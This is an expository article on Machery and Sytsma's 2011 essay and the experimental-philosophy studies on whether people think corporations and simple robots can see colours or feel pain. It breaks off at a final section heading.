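# "Robot Pains and Corporate Feelings": Machery and Sytsma's 2011 essay on which things people think can feel

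## The essay and the question it asks

"Robot Pains and Corporate Feelings" is a short essay by the philosophers Edouard Machery and Justin Sytsma, published at the start of 2011 in The Philosophers' Magazine, a quarterly for general readers. It is about how ordinary people understand experiences such as feeling a pain or seeing something red. Philosophers of mind have a standard account of what such experiences have in common, and some have assumed that everyone else holds it too, even if few people could put it into words. Machery and Sytsma thought recent findings cast doubt on this assumption. By 2011, robots and corporations had become common test cases in surveys about which things people think can feel.

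Machery worked in the University of Pittsburgh's department of history and philosophy of science and had published *Doing without Concepts*, a book on the psychology of concepts, in 2009. Scientific American described Sytsma as a graduate student in its account of the pair's robot surveys. He now teaches at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand.

PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophical work, lists Machery as the essay's first author and gives its location as pages 78 to 82 of issue 52, for the first quarter of 2011. The next piece, *What is x-phi good for?* (2011), starts on page 83 and is by David Papineau, a sceptic about experimental philosophy ("x-phi"). The publisher's page for the issue lists Papineau's piece under the heading "Experimental Philosophy", so the essay almost certainly belonged to a group of pieces on that subject.

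Machery's own *Publications* page omits "Robot Pains and Corporate Feelings" but lists "Consciousness raising: How do ordinary people understand subjective experiences", by the same two authors, in the same magazine and quarter, and on the same pages, 79 to 82. Unless one of the page ranges is wrong, this is one essay with two titles. Perhaps Machery kept a working title that the magazine's editors replaced, but no record confirms this.

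### "Something it is like"

The account of experience at issue goes back to Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" Nagel proposed that a creature has conscious mental states exactly when there is "something that it is like to be" that creature, for the creature itself. The phrase became common in the philosophy of mind. Bats find their way by listening for the echoes of their own cries. Nagel thought a zoologist could learn everything about how a bat's ears and brain do this and still have no idea what it is like for the bat.

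Philosophers have since applied the phrase to single mental states as well as to whole creatures. There is something it is like to feel the pain of a stubbed toe or to see the red of a ripe tomato. They call what these states share phenomenal consciousness. In the abstract of a later overview, "Attributions of Consciousness", on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, Sytsma gives the usual definition, which is that a mental state is phenomenally conscious if and only if it has phenomenal qualities, and a creature is phenomenally conscious if and only if it has such states. The phenomenal qualities in the two examples are the way the toe hurts and the way the red looks.

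That definition only helps someone who already knows what a phenomenal quality is, and philosophers mostly explain the idea with examples. In *Is There Anything It Is Like to Be a Bat?*, Peter Hacker (2002), a critic of this way of talking, quotes a typical list from John Searle, which includes the taste of beer, the sound of Beethoven's Ninth and the smell of a rose. Searle even holds that there is something it is like to think that two plus two equals four. Other philosophers would distinguish beliefs and calculations from experiences, but hardly anyone in this tradition would deny that pain and seeing red have phenomenal qualities.

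Philosophers group feeling pain with seeing red because each has a phenomenal quality, but the two have little else in common. A pain is a bodily sensation, and usually an unpleasant one. Seeing red is a perception of something outside the body, and most of the time it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. People who have never read any philosophy might well put the two in different categories, and researchers can find out whether they do.

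Nagel argued that no description of what a mental state does, or of what it is about, captures its subjective character, because the same description could be true of robots that behaved like people "though they experienced nothing". In a footnote, Nagel allowed that such robots might be impossible. The argument did not lead Nagel to reject physicalism, the view that everything is physical. According to the lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minds and Machines* (2011), Nagel concluded that we have no conception of how physicalism might be true, though we could still have good reason to believe it.

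David Chalmers later gave the difficulty its current name, the hard problem of consciousness. The problem is to explain why physical processes come with phenomenal consciousness at all. A neuroscientist who had traced every step from a burnt finger to a cry of "ouch" would still have to explain why the burn hurts.

### Why ask the public?

None of this obviously calls for a survey, since each of us seems able to look at a tomato and tell whether there is something it is like to see red.

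In the abstract of his 2014 article "Attributions of Consciousness", listed on PhilPeople, Sytsma observes that arguments for the existence of phenomenal consciousness often come down to the claim that it is obvious to anyone who sees or hears. Philosophers make similar appeals about pain. On the standard philosophical view, a pain exists only when it is experienced, so nobody could have a pain without feeling it. Sytsma and Reuter report in *Experimental Philosophy of Pain* that defenders of this view typically support it by saying that it matches common sense.

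If phenomenal consciousness is obvious in ordinary experience, ordinary people should notice it without philosophical training, since they see tomatoes and stub their toes as often as philosophers do. A philosopher could reply that it is obvious only to people who attend to their experience in the right way. That may be true, but this reply relies on trained observers, and a critic can fairly ask whether their training taught them to notice something or taught them a theory.

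Experimental philosophers try to check claims of this kind. *Experimental Philosophy*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), defines the practice as using systematic empirical observation to test empirical claims that come up in philosophical theorising. The most common tool is the vignette, a short story that participants read before answering a question about it.

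One of their examples concerns free will. Philosophers have often asserted that ordinary people start out as incompatibilists, meaning they think nobody acts freely in a world where earlier events fix everything that happens. In 2006 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked 86 people to imagine a universe that starts over again and again from the same conditions under the same laws, so that a woman named Jill decides to steal a necklace every time. About two thirds said Jill decided of her own free will, contrary to what the philosophers had predicted, though the share was notably lower when other researchers repeated the study.

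In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe randomly divided 41 people into two groups and described a similar universe to both. They asked one group in general terms whether a person there could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 percent said no. They told the other group about a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, and asked whether he was fully morally responsible. Only 28 percent said no. The answer depended heavily on how the researchers framed the question, which is a useful caution for reading survey results on robots. The samples were also small, and Sytsma and colleagues concede that some early work in the field falls short of present standards in sample size and statistical reporting.

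Some philosophers find out what people think by simply asking around. Frank Jackson, who thinks that analysing everyday concepts is central to philosophy, has suggested that it is generally enough to consult one's own intuitions or try a case on one's students. Experimental philosophers reply that students who vote by a show of hands can copy each other and may defer to the professor, and that a professor who hopes for a certain answer may overcount the hands raised for it. Having a neutral person hand out separate questionnaires, and counting the answers carefully, removes most of these problems.

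A more basic objection is that the public's opinions are irrelevant, however well they are collected. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, raised it in *Studying folk morality*, a blog post of 28 February 2011. The post criticized *Is Morality Relative?*, a recent essay by Knobe in the same magazine about surveys on whether moral questions have objective answers. Pigliucci (2011) asked why philosophers should learn from folk morality when physicists do not learn from folk physics, and added that literary critics do not poll the public about Shakespeare.

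This is a fair general warning, since nobody should settle what consciousness is by majority vote. But some philosophers, unlike physicists arguing for electrons, offer the public's agreement, or something close to it, as a reason to believe in phenomenal consciousness. Knobe's essay contains the right reply. Philosophers such as Jackson and Michael Smith had built arguments on the premise that ordinary moral thought is objectivist, and Knobe complained that nobody had offered any real evidence for it. When a philosopher's argument relies on a claim about what people think, that claim can be false and needs evidence like any other.

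### From obviousness to a prediction

A researcher cannot just ask people whether they believe in phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Machery, in a paper of 2009 on how to study such intuitions, define ordinary people as those without training in philosophy or cognitive science, who therefore lack the technical vocabulary. The everyday word "experience" is not a safe substitute either. Sytsma and Fischer (2023) review a string of doubts, from linguists as well as philosophers, about whether English speakers ever use it in the philosophers' sense. ("Work experience" has nothing to do with what it is like to see red.)

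Researchers can test indirectly whether phenomenal consciousness is obvious before any theory by looking at how people classify particular mental states. One of the abstracts on PhilPeople gives the reasoning. If phenomenal consciousness is obvious, lay people should sort mental states roughly as philosophers do, and in particular they should treat the standard examples, such as pain and seeing red, alike. If they don't, that is evidence that phenomenal consciousness is not obvious.

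Everyone agrees that a normal human both sees red and feels pain, so a test of whether people treat the two states differently needs another kind of subject. Robots and corporations are useful because people could say they have one state but not the other. It does not matter much for this purpose whether a robot like the one in the story exists.

The idea that people will sort things by a feature if it is obvious to them is an important assumption. People can be well aware of a feature and still not sort by it. Everybody knows that coins have weight, for example, but shoppers sort them by value. People might also sort things as the philosophers' concept predicts without having that concept. Someone who credits a dog with pain may be thinking only of its nerves or its yelping. Sytsma and Machery therefore required stronger evidence that ordinary people have the concept than a willingness to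 ascribe the right states to some agents.

### What Machery and Sytsma claim

According to the abstract of "Robot Pains and Corporate Feelings", most philosophers of mind agree with Nagel that what marks out a subjective experience is that there is something it is like to have it. The abstract adds that philosophers have sometimes speculated that ordinary people share this conception, "perhaps implicitly", but that some recent findings cast doubt on this.

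The view in doubt must be the one about ordinary people, because no survey of the public could show that Nagel was wrong about experiences. The abstract contains no argument that he was wrong, and it mentions no particular findings. By 2011, the published evidence included surveys on corporations, which began to appear in 2008, and an experiment that Sytsma and Machery published in 2010, in which people said that a simple robot saw red but denied that it felt pain.

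The words "perhaps implicitly" make the philosophers' speculation harder to refute. The idea is that ordinary people rely on the notion of phenomenal consciousness without naming it or being able to define it, much as they follow rules of grammar that they could not state. But an implicit conception should still affect what people say about particular cases, and the surveys test for those effects.

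"Cast doubt" is also mild compared with what Machery and Sytsma write elsewhere. In the abstract of their 2010 paper, "Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience", on PhilPeople, they say flatly that philosophers and ordinary people do not conceive of subjective experience in the same way. In *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions* (2011), they maintain that their findings undermine a common justification for thinking the hard problem is real. If that justification was that phenomenal consciousness is obvious, and most people don't find it obvious, then those who believe in the hard problem need another reason.

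Undermining a justification for a belief does not show that the belief is false. Sytsma had already taken the stronger position in a 2009 article, "Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness", where he denied that phenomenal consciousness exists. A reader can accept everything in the magazine essay's abstract and still reject that denial, because there might be good theoretical grounds for believing in phenomenal consciousness even if the public had never heard of it.

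The essay's thesis also does not depend on whether any robot or corporation actually feels anything. People may be wrong when they say that a robot sees red or that it cannot feel pain, but their answers are still evidence of how they think about seeing and pain.

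## Can a corporation feel? The studies from 2008 on

Newspapers report that a company wants a bigger market share or believes that a rival is in trouble, and readers don't find this strange. Philosophers call an organisation a "group agent" when people describe it this way, as if it had aims and beliefs of its own. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published a set of studies on which mental states people attribute to such groups, and in particular whether they attribute feelings. A corporation was a good test case because it pursues goals and takes in information but, as Knobe points out in *Finding the Mind in the Body* (2011), has no head, torso or limbs.

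### Rating sentences about Acme

Knobe and Prinz asked participants to rate ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five credited Acme with states such as believing, wanting and deciding, which philosophers do not usually count as phenomenally conscious. Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that the average ratings for these sentences ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five credited Acme with joy, depression, excruciating pain, a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising and a vivid mental image of a purple square, and their averages ranged from 2.1 to 4.7. Reuter gives two individual scores in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, 6.3 for intending to release a new product and 3.7 for experiencing great joy.

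Knobe and Prinz also looked at how people write about real companies. They found many phrases like "Microsoft intends" and none like "Microsoft feels happy".

Knobe and Prinz then tested whether all emotions sound wrong for a company or only feelings do. They compared sentences about the same emotion with and without the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 5.3, but "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" scored 1.9. They concluded that people are willing to say a company is upset, but not that it feels anything.

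In another study they described a chair that a sorceress had given a mind, so that it could think, plan and complain. Participants gave an average answer of 5.6 out of 7 when asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, and 1.8 when asked the same about Acme. A chair looks no more like a human than a company does, so Knobe and Prinz suggested that people may object to saying Acme has feelings because it is made up of other agents.

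They concluded that even people who have never studied philosophy have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. They also concluded that people deny corporations this kind of consciousness because of what corporations are made of, not because of what they do or fail to do.

Knobe presented the findings to a general audience in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, which discussed corporations alongside robots and God. He wrote that people accept that all three can have thoughts of some kind, but not that they can feel. Psychologists who compared God directly with Google found the same pattern of answers for both. Knobe counted Sytsma and Machery's robot studies among the evidence and wrote that all the robot experiments "arrived at the same basic answer". That does not fit the results the pair later published, in which participants were willing to say that a robot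 saw red.

### Sytsma and Machery's reply

Sytsma and Machery thought the corporation studies could not support the first part of the conclusion. They argued that to establish that ordinary people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, researchers must show that people are willing to ascribe states such as pain and joy to some agents and not to others, and that this does not simply reflect differences in what the agents do or in their functional organisation.

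The second requirement is there because, as with the yelping dog, people may be judging by behaviour alone. Acme cannot smile, laugh or, as Sytsma and Machery note, wag its tail, so someone with no notion of "what it is like" would still find it weird to say that Acme is experiencing great joy. People may still have the concept and use behaviour as a guide to when it applies, but a study in which behaviour varies along with everything else is no evidence that they have it.

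Knobe and Prinz had seen the problem and answered it briefly. They said a company could easily have a state with the same functional role as depression, meaning the same sort of causes and effects. For example, Microsoft might have a department that watches cash flow. When cash runs low, it warns the other departments, which stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes.

This is ingenious but does not help much, because the question is what participants assumed about Acme, and nobody had told them it was organised this way. Sytsma and Machery also doubted that people think of depression so abstractly. They looked up its signs on the first Google result and found insomnia, changes in appetite and persistent headaches. It is hard to see how a company could have any of these.

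To support the argument, their first study had 22 students at the University of Pittsburgh rate sentences about Acme's behaviour rather than its mind. "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" scored 6.7 and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. Another 51 students rated Knobe and Prinz's original ten sentences and again produced a gap, giving 5.8 for believing that profits will rise and 1.6 for excruciating pain. The two gaps were similar in size. "Acme Corporation has insomnia" scored 2.0, close to the 1.9 for "Acme Corporation is getting depressed".

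The comparison shows that people do not regard a company as behaving like a person, although Knobe and Prinz's inference required that they do. It was already obvious that companies don't do things like eat burritos. The comparison does not prove that missing behaviour is why corporate joy sounds odd, but Knobe and Prinz claimed to have found a concept, so it was up to them to rule out this alternative.

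The "feeling" sentences needed a separate explanation because both versions were about Acme, so no difference between companies and people could account for the result. The problem was that the sentences without "feeling" said what Acme was upset about or what it regretted, while the sentences with "feeling" did not. When Sytsma and Machery moved the extra phrase to the "feeling" sentences, the ratings reversed. "Feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" was rated 3.9, compared with 3.0 for "upset", and "feeling regret about its recent decision" was rated 3.9, compared with 3.2 for "regrets". Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level, and "Acme Corporation regrets" may have sounded weird because it is barely a finished sentence.

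Moving the phrase also left the comparison just as lopsided, but in the opposite direction. It helps to put the ratings from both papers side by side.

| Sentence about Acme | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
|---|---|---|
| Upset, reason given | 5.3 (2008) | 3.9 (2009) |
| Upset, no reason given | 3.0 (2009) | 1.9 (2008) |
| Regret, reason given | 6.1 (2008) | 3.9 (2009) |
| Regret, no reason given | 3.2 (2009) | 2.8 (2008) |

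Giving a reason raised the ratings in every case, as Sytsma and Machery suspected. But the version with "feeling" also scored lower in every row. This is weak evidence that the word still mattered, because each row mixes two different groups of participants.

A third study avoided the problem by leaving out the reason. Forty-eight students read about a stockbroker who defines depression as a drop in activity that gives time to reflect, then applies the definition to Acme much as Knobe and Prinz had applied it to Microsoft. Half the students rated the statement that Acme "is depressed" and half that it "is feeling depressed". The averages were 4.1 and 4.0, both about the midpoint of the scale. A sample of this size had roughly a three in four chance of detecting a large effect, so the study could easily have missed a small one. But it showed nothing like the drop of more than three points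 that Knobe and Prinz had found.

Sytsma and Machery concluded that researchers should study group agents and phenomenal consciousness separately. To test whether people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, they wanted an individual that could behave like a human but was different enough from us that someone with the concept would probably deny that it has experiences. A corporation is too unlike a human. An android such as Data from *Star Trek* is so much like us that people might credit it with every mental state. A simple robot that does not look human falls in between, and researchers can describe it and a man doing the same task in the same words.

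They admitted that their objection might apply to their own proposal, because people could assume that the man can do things the robot cannot. They hoped only to reduce the problem. They also chose a more modest question, asking whether ordinary people give the same answers as philosophers instead of whether ordinary people have the concept.

### Balancing the sentences

A year later, Arico (2010) ran the experiment that the table shows was needed. In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, he took twelve sentences and varied whether each was about a group or a person, whether it contained a word like "feeling" or "experiencing", and whether it supplied a context. Participants might read that McDonald's is upset, that McDonald's is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling, or that someone called Donald is feeling upset about it.

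The word "feeling" made no significant difference to how natural the sentences sounded. Context made sentences about groups, like "The Giants felt proud after they won the Super Bowl," sound much more natural, but sentences about individuals sounded just as natural without it. Judging by the statistics, there were only about sixty participants, so the study could have missed a modest effect of "feeling," but it should have detected the large effect that Knobe and Prinz relied on.

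Arico also criticised Sytsma and Machery for never asking participants to rate the same mental states in individuals. Arico found it mysterious how a difference between companies and people could explain why one sentence about a company sounds better than another about the same company. I think they have an answer, though.

A corporation's lack of a body would count against its feeling joy, which has typical bodily signs, but not against its intending to release a product, which has none.

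Arico's sentences without "feeling" include "The battalion is in excruciating pain", and any philosopher would count excruciating pain as phenomenally conscious however the sentence is worded. Arico, with some misgivings, followed the custom of classing sentences by their vocabulary. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that "feeling" is the everyday marker of phenomenal consciousness, but it does not show that people find corporate pain as natural as corporate belief.

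In the same year, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian asked whether this reluctance is the same everywhere. They were responding to the philosopher Ned Block's argument against functionalism, the view that to have a mental state is to have something that plays the right functional role. Block argued that if functionalism were true, the citizens of China could give the whole nation a mind by organising themselves in the right way, which seems absurd. In extracts quoted by the blogger Soyo_Kim (2025) in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, Huebner and colleagues reply that this sense of absurdity may come partly from Western culture. They cite earlier research in which East Asian participants were far more willing than Western ones to treat a collective as an agent.

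Reuter reports that Huebner and colleagues replicated Knobe and Prinz's results but found significant differences between cultures. The Hong Kong participants distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than the Americans did. They were students on English-language courses at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and they answered in English, as Arico notes, so their answers are weak evidence of what people in China generally would say. But if the strength of the intuition varies even this much, philosophers should hesitate to call it common sense.

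### The company or its members

All these studies rest on the assumption that a sentence naming Acme is about the corporation itself, but it might be about the people who work there. When someone says that the sorority regrets its decision, they may mean only that its members do.

Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, tested whether people who ascribe mental states to a group have its members in mind. The study was part of a wider argument against what they call the discontinuity view, which holds that people ascribe thoughts but not feelings to things without a biological body. Participants replaced the name of a group with a pronoun, where "they" suggests the speaker means the members and "it" suggests the organisation. They were more likely to choose "they" when the sentence ascribed a mental state, and it made no difference whether that state was a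 thought or a feeling.

Pronouns are an imperfect guide, since people say "they" of a bank or a phone company without thinking of anyone in particular. But if this reading is right, it removes a premise that Knobe and Prinz needed. As Phelan explains in the blog post *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, such sentences support the view that feelings require a body only if people are talking about groups as distinct from their members. If people mean the members, they haven't attributed a mind to Acme at all, so their sentences don't show that they think it has a mind without feelings.

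In a brain-imaging study by Knobe, Anna Jenkins, David Dodell-Feder and Rebecca Saxe, people who read about a corporation's intentions showed activity in brain regions associated with thinking about other minds, especially the right temporoparietal junction. This makes it less likely that talk of a corporation's intentions is merely a figure of speech, but the readers may have been thinking about the employees' minds.

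The members' reading also doesn't explain why "Acme is experiencing great joy" sounds odd, since employees can be joyful as easily as they can believe that profits will rise. Context may be part of the explanation. When a sentence mentions the Super Bowl, everyone knows which Giants are proud and why, but when a sentence mentions joy at Acme without any context, it is hard to tell who is joyful.

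### Where the corporate evidence stands

The effect of the word "feeling" disappeared once researchers corrected Knobe and Prinz's design. But Sytsma and Machery still found a clear difference when they repeated the original contrast between a company that intends to release a product and a company in excruciating pain, even though they were trying to undermine the conclusion that Knobe and Prinz drew from it. Wyrwa (2022) therefore overstates the result in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* by writing that the correction made the difference between phenomenal and non-phenomenal states disappear.

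People find it odd to ascribe pain or joy to a corporation, at least when they are given no context, and Reuter accordingly lists group agents among the things that people generally do not think capable of conscious experience. It is much less clear why. Reuter sees some consensus that an entity's physical make-up is central to whether people credit it with conscious states, but notes that Phelan and Wesley Buckwalter disagree. In the abstract of "Attribution functionalism" (2026), on PhilPeople's *Mark Phelan* page, Phelan has since argued from two new studies that the entities with bodies in the key experiments on embodiment also had richer abilities. Sytsma and Machery made much the same complaint about Acme in 2009.

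Knobe conceded part of the point in 2011. He wrote that corporations differ from human beings in many ways, any of which could explain the results.

Philosophers argue on other grounds about whether corporations really lack feelings. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) tentatively argues, against Eric Schwitzgebel, that group agents have no phenomenal consciousness. He bases his argument on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, rather than on what sounds weird to people.

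## Seeing red and feeling pain: the robot experiments of 2010

Sytsma and Machery argued that a simple robot would be a better test case than a corporation, and a year later they published experiments with such a robot. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009), they compared the answers of philosophers and lay people. The paper appeared online in September 2009 and in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2010.

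### Jimmy, Timmy and the red box

The robot is named Jimmy. Sytsma writes in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that Jimmy was modeled on Shakey, a real robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s, and that the story's picture resembled a slimmed-down Shakey. Later versions of the story mention a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Participants read about either Jimmy or his human counterpart, Timmy.

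In the task Wyrwa describes, an agent, either a robot or a human, is in a room with a red, a blue and a green box and has to put the red one in front of the door. In one version the agent succeeds, and participants answered the question "Did Jimmy [or Timmy] see red?" In the other version the red box gives the agent an electric shock, the agent does not try to move it again, and participants answered whether Jimmy or Timmy felt pain. They used a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes"), and Sytsma and Machery also asked them to explain their answers.

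Jimmy and Timmy do the same things in matching stories, so their visible behavior can't explain any difference in people's answers about them.

Sytsma and Machery expected philosophers to say that Timmy saw red and felt pain, and that Jimmy did neither, because a simple machine would not strike them as phenomenally conscious. Lay people should give the same answers if they share this concept of phenomenal consciousness.

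As expected, the philosophers denied that Jimmy saw red or felt pain. The lay participants agreed about pain but tended to say that Jimmy saw red. Because this was the only disagreement about the robot, the case against the philosophers depends entirely on what lay people meant by "saw red". Several critics have raised the ambiguity objection, which is that lay people meant only that Jimmy detected red.

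Sytsma later corrected some flaws in the original stories. "Seeing red" is also an English idiom for being angry, and a few participants' comments suggested they had read it that way, so the target box is blue in later versions. Sytsma and Machery also removed language that made Jimmy sound human, and had Jimmy repeat the task on three more days in case a sceptical reader attributed a single success to luck.

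These changes did not remove the pattern. In a later study, Sytsma and Machery also varied whether Jimmy had a face, shown on a computer monitor with changing expressions. With or without the face, lay people tended to say that Jimmy saw blue but did not feel pain. This counts against one simple explanation of the original result, that people deny Jimmy feels pain because it cannot grimace.

### The argument about obviousness

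With these answers in hand, Sytsma and Machery's argument from obviousness has four steps, and each needs an assumption.

1. If phenomenal consciousness is obvious from one's own experience, lay people should treat seeing red and feeling pain alike, as philosophers do. This assumes that people sort states by a feature they find obvious, and that nothing else they believe about the robot separates the two states.
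2. Lay people do not treat them alike, since they say that Jimmy sees red and deny that it feels pain. This assumes that they take "see red" and "feel pain" to refer to the states philosophers have in mind.
3. It follows that the existence of phenomenal consciousness is not obvious from one's own experience. This assumes that "obvious" means obvious to people in general, and not only to those with philosophical training.
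4. One common reason for believing in the hard problem is therefore weaker than it seemed. This assumes that philosophers really do rely on phenomenal consciousness being obvious.

The last of these assumptions is the easiest to grant. One writer whom Wyrwa quotes calls phenomenal consciousness "the most folk psychologically obvious thing or feature" that the standard examples share. Ned Block has written of a "common-sense conception of subjective experience". Sytsma and Machery complained in 2009 that this idea had shaped the debate although nobody had adequately tested it.

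It is much harder to be sure that no other belief about Jimmy leads people to treat the two states differently. Some people are born unable to feel pain. If the story were about a man with this condition, philosophers and lay people alike would say that he saw red but felt no pain when the box shocked him. Nobody would infer that they lacked the concept of phenomenal consciousness, because their answers would reflect what they believe about his nerves. Lay people may similarly think that Jimmy has a camera to see with but nothing to feel pain with.

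Sytsma and Machery can point out that Jimmy left the box alone after the shock, much as a person in pain would, but a machine with a safety switch would do the same. The comparison with philosophers is also inconclusive, because philosophers may have denied that Jimmy saw red due to stricter views about which things are conscious. A lay person could share their concept but apply it more readily to robots with cameras.

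The experiment also supports some conclusions better than others. Wyrwa quotes Sytsma and Machery as saying that the philosophers' concept "is not how the folk understand subjective experience". This is stronger than saying that phenomenal consciousness isn't obvious, and neither claim implies that lay people can't grasp the idea.

In the abstract of *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, Sytsma (2018) calls the 2010 findings "preliminary evidence". That seems about right for the first experiment, which tested a definite prediction on the two examples philosophers most often use. The prediction failed, but we need to know why people answered as they did to tell whether the idea that phenomenal consciousness is obvious was wrong, or an assumption about robots was.

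### Valence

Sytsma and Machery proposed that lay people distinguish states by valence, that is, by whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for the one who has it. On this account, people say that Jimmy sees red because seeing red need not have a valence, and they deny that it feels pain because they doubt that anything can be pleasant or unpleasant for a simple robot.

The proposal also predicts that people will deny that Jimmy feels anger, because anger has valence, and in Sytsma and Machery's second study they did. Sytsma later recalled that a common saying had helped shape the idea. Everybody has heard that robots cannot feel pain or emotion, but there is no similar saying that robots cannot see. The saying makes sense if valence is what people care about, since pains and emotions are good or bad to be in.

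People may deny that Jimmy feels pain or anger simply because films and stories have taught them to say this about robots, without applying any general principle about valence. Pain and anger also share features other than being unpleasant; English speakers "feel" both, for example, but "see" red. Comparing two unpleasant feelings with one neutral perception cannot show which of these differences matters.

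Smell allows a better test because this one sense gives us pleasant experiences (fresh bread), unpleasant ones (rotten meat) and neutral ones. If the valence account is correct, people should be more willing to say that a robot smelled something neutral than that it smelled something pleasant or unpleasant. The verb and the sense organ are the same in each case, so neither could explain a difference.

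Buckwalter and Phelan ran two experiments on a simple robot, one on smells and the other on felt emotions, and found that people's answers depended on what they assumed about the robot's function, not on valence. For example, people might find it natural to say that a robot built to find gas leaks smelled something, but odd to say so of an identical-looking robot built to move furniture, however pleasant or unpleasant the smell.

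This result threatens the main argument as well as the valence account. Buckwalter and Phelan argue that Sytsma and Machery's findings reflect what people believe about the robot, not what they believe about the nature of experience. If they are right, lay people could think of seeing red and feeling pain as the same sort of state and still suppose that Jimmy is capable of only one of them. The prediction in the first step of the argument would then fail for a reason unrelated to whether phenomenal consciousness is obvious.

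Sytsma and Machery had foreseen a risk of this kind when they proposed using a robot. Jimmy and Timmy behave the same way in the story, but readers could still make their own assumptions about everything else, including whether anyone had given Jimmy the means to feel pain.

But Buckwalter and Phelan's result does not show that lay people have the philosophers' concept. People who judge whether a robot smells something by how it functions may not be thinking about what the experience is like, which Nagel thought such considerations leave out. They would give the same answers whether they took the right functions as a sign that the robot has an experience or thought that smelling is nothing more than performing those functions.

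### The naive account

Sytsma also abandoned the valence account. In *Revisiting the Valence Account*, Sytsma (2013) presented new evidence against it and offered a different explanation, which he calls the naive account, of the contrast between red and pain. According to this account, lay people take both colours and pains to be qualities of things outside the mind and brain. They think the red is on the surface of the box and stays there when nobody is looking, and that the pain is in the injured foot and can stay there when nobody is feeling it.

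On this view, people reason roughly as follows. The box is red, and Jimmy has a camera and picks out the right box, so Jimmy sees the red that is there. To feel pain, Jimmy would need a pain somewhere in its body. People think that pains occur in flesh, and Jimmy has no flesh, so they conclude that it has no pain to feel.

Sytsma tested this with a story about a woman who loses a hand in an accident. For some participants, her doctors replace it with a hard, metallic robotic hand, and for others with a soft, fleshy bioengineered one. People were significantly more likely to say she felt pain when the hand was fleshy. In a parallel story about a woman who loses her eyes, people were as likely to say she saw red with robotic eyes as with bioengineered ones.

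The woman is human in all the stories, so a belief that robots have no inner life cannot explain why people attribute less pain to her when her hand is metal. The valence account does not readily explain this either, since a pain would be just as unpleasant for her whichever hand she had.

People's assumptions about function could also explain the difference. They may assume that engineers build artificial eyes to restore sight, so the woman can see red with either kind of eye. They may also assume that engineers build a robotic hand to grip things and don't bother to make it hurt. The metal would then matter only because it suggests that nothing in the hand will send a pain signal to her brain. A researcher could separate the two explanations by telling participants that both hands have working pain sensors and checking whether the difference remains.

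Surveys about pain that don't mention robots give the naive account independent support. When Sytsma described two views of pain to lay people, most rejected the view that pains are mental states and accepted the view that they are states of the body. Most also accepted that there can be unfelt pains, which the standard philosophical view rules out. In two further studies, about an injured man distracted from a severe pain, a majority said that he had a pain he did not feel.

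Sytsma also asked people in a classroom about conjoined twins who stub a toe they share. If a pain is a mental state, the twins must have two pains, one each, but if it is a state of the toe, there is only one. A majority said that the twins felt one and the same pain. In a later online study with a similar story, 68.5 percent of the 317 people who passed a comprehension check gave this answer.

"The same pain" is slightly ambiguous, since two people whose headaches are alike can be said to have the same headache. Another story in the online study avoids this problem. Johnny and Tommy, who are also conjoined twins, drop a weight on their shared foot, and a nurse gives a painkiller to Johnny only. When the doctor presses on the foot, Tommy cries out and Johnny says that it doesn't hurt at all. Of the 300 people who passed the check, 83.7 percent said that there was a pain in the foot which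 Johnny did not feel.

Some of them may have been speaking loosely, as people do when they tell a doctor about a pain in the foot. When the researchers reworded the answers to say that there "actually" was a pain in the foot, the figure hardly changed, at 84.0 percent of 131 people. When the answers said that the pain was "literally" in the foot, it fell to 65.7 percent of 166. Loose talk probably accounts for some of the answers, but most people still placed the pain in the foot even with the literal wording.

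If pains are in the body, a person should also be able to seem to feel one that isn't there. In another survey, 67.3 percent of 110 participants agreed to some degree that a person could hallucinate a throbbing pain. The average rating was 5.03 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the 4.95 for hallucinating a demonic voice. On the standard view, anyone who seems to feel a pain really has one, so hallucinating a pain is impossible.

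The evidence about colour bears on a claim by Daniel Dennett, a sceptic about phenomenal qualities. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Sytsma reads Dennett as claiming that ordinary people take the colours they see to be phenomenal qualities. Sytsma objected in 2010 that this is an empirical question, and his studies suggested that ordinary people take colours to belong to objects.

This evidence supports the naive account better than the valence account, at least for colours and pains. It is less clear how the naive account applies to anger, which people also said Jimmy did not feel. The valence account covered both pain and anger, but the naive account needs some addition to explain the result for anger, because anger does not seem to be located in a damaged part of the body as a pain does in a stubbed toe.

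A believer in phenomenal consciousness can accept the naive account fairly easily. The participants who said that Johnny did not feel the pain in his foot distinguished the pain from the feeling of it. There could still be something it is like for Tommy to feel that pain, wherever the pain is, and we can't learn whether people think so from a survey about where pains are. But the account raises a problem for the usual way of introducing the idea. Philosophers explain phenomenal qualities by pointing to the redness of a tomato or the hurt of a stubbed toe, and most lay people seem to think these qualities are in the tomato and the toe.

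## Objections, replies and later tests, 2011 to 2026

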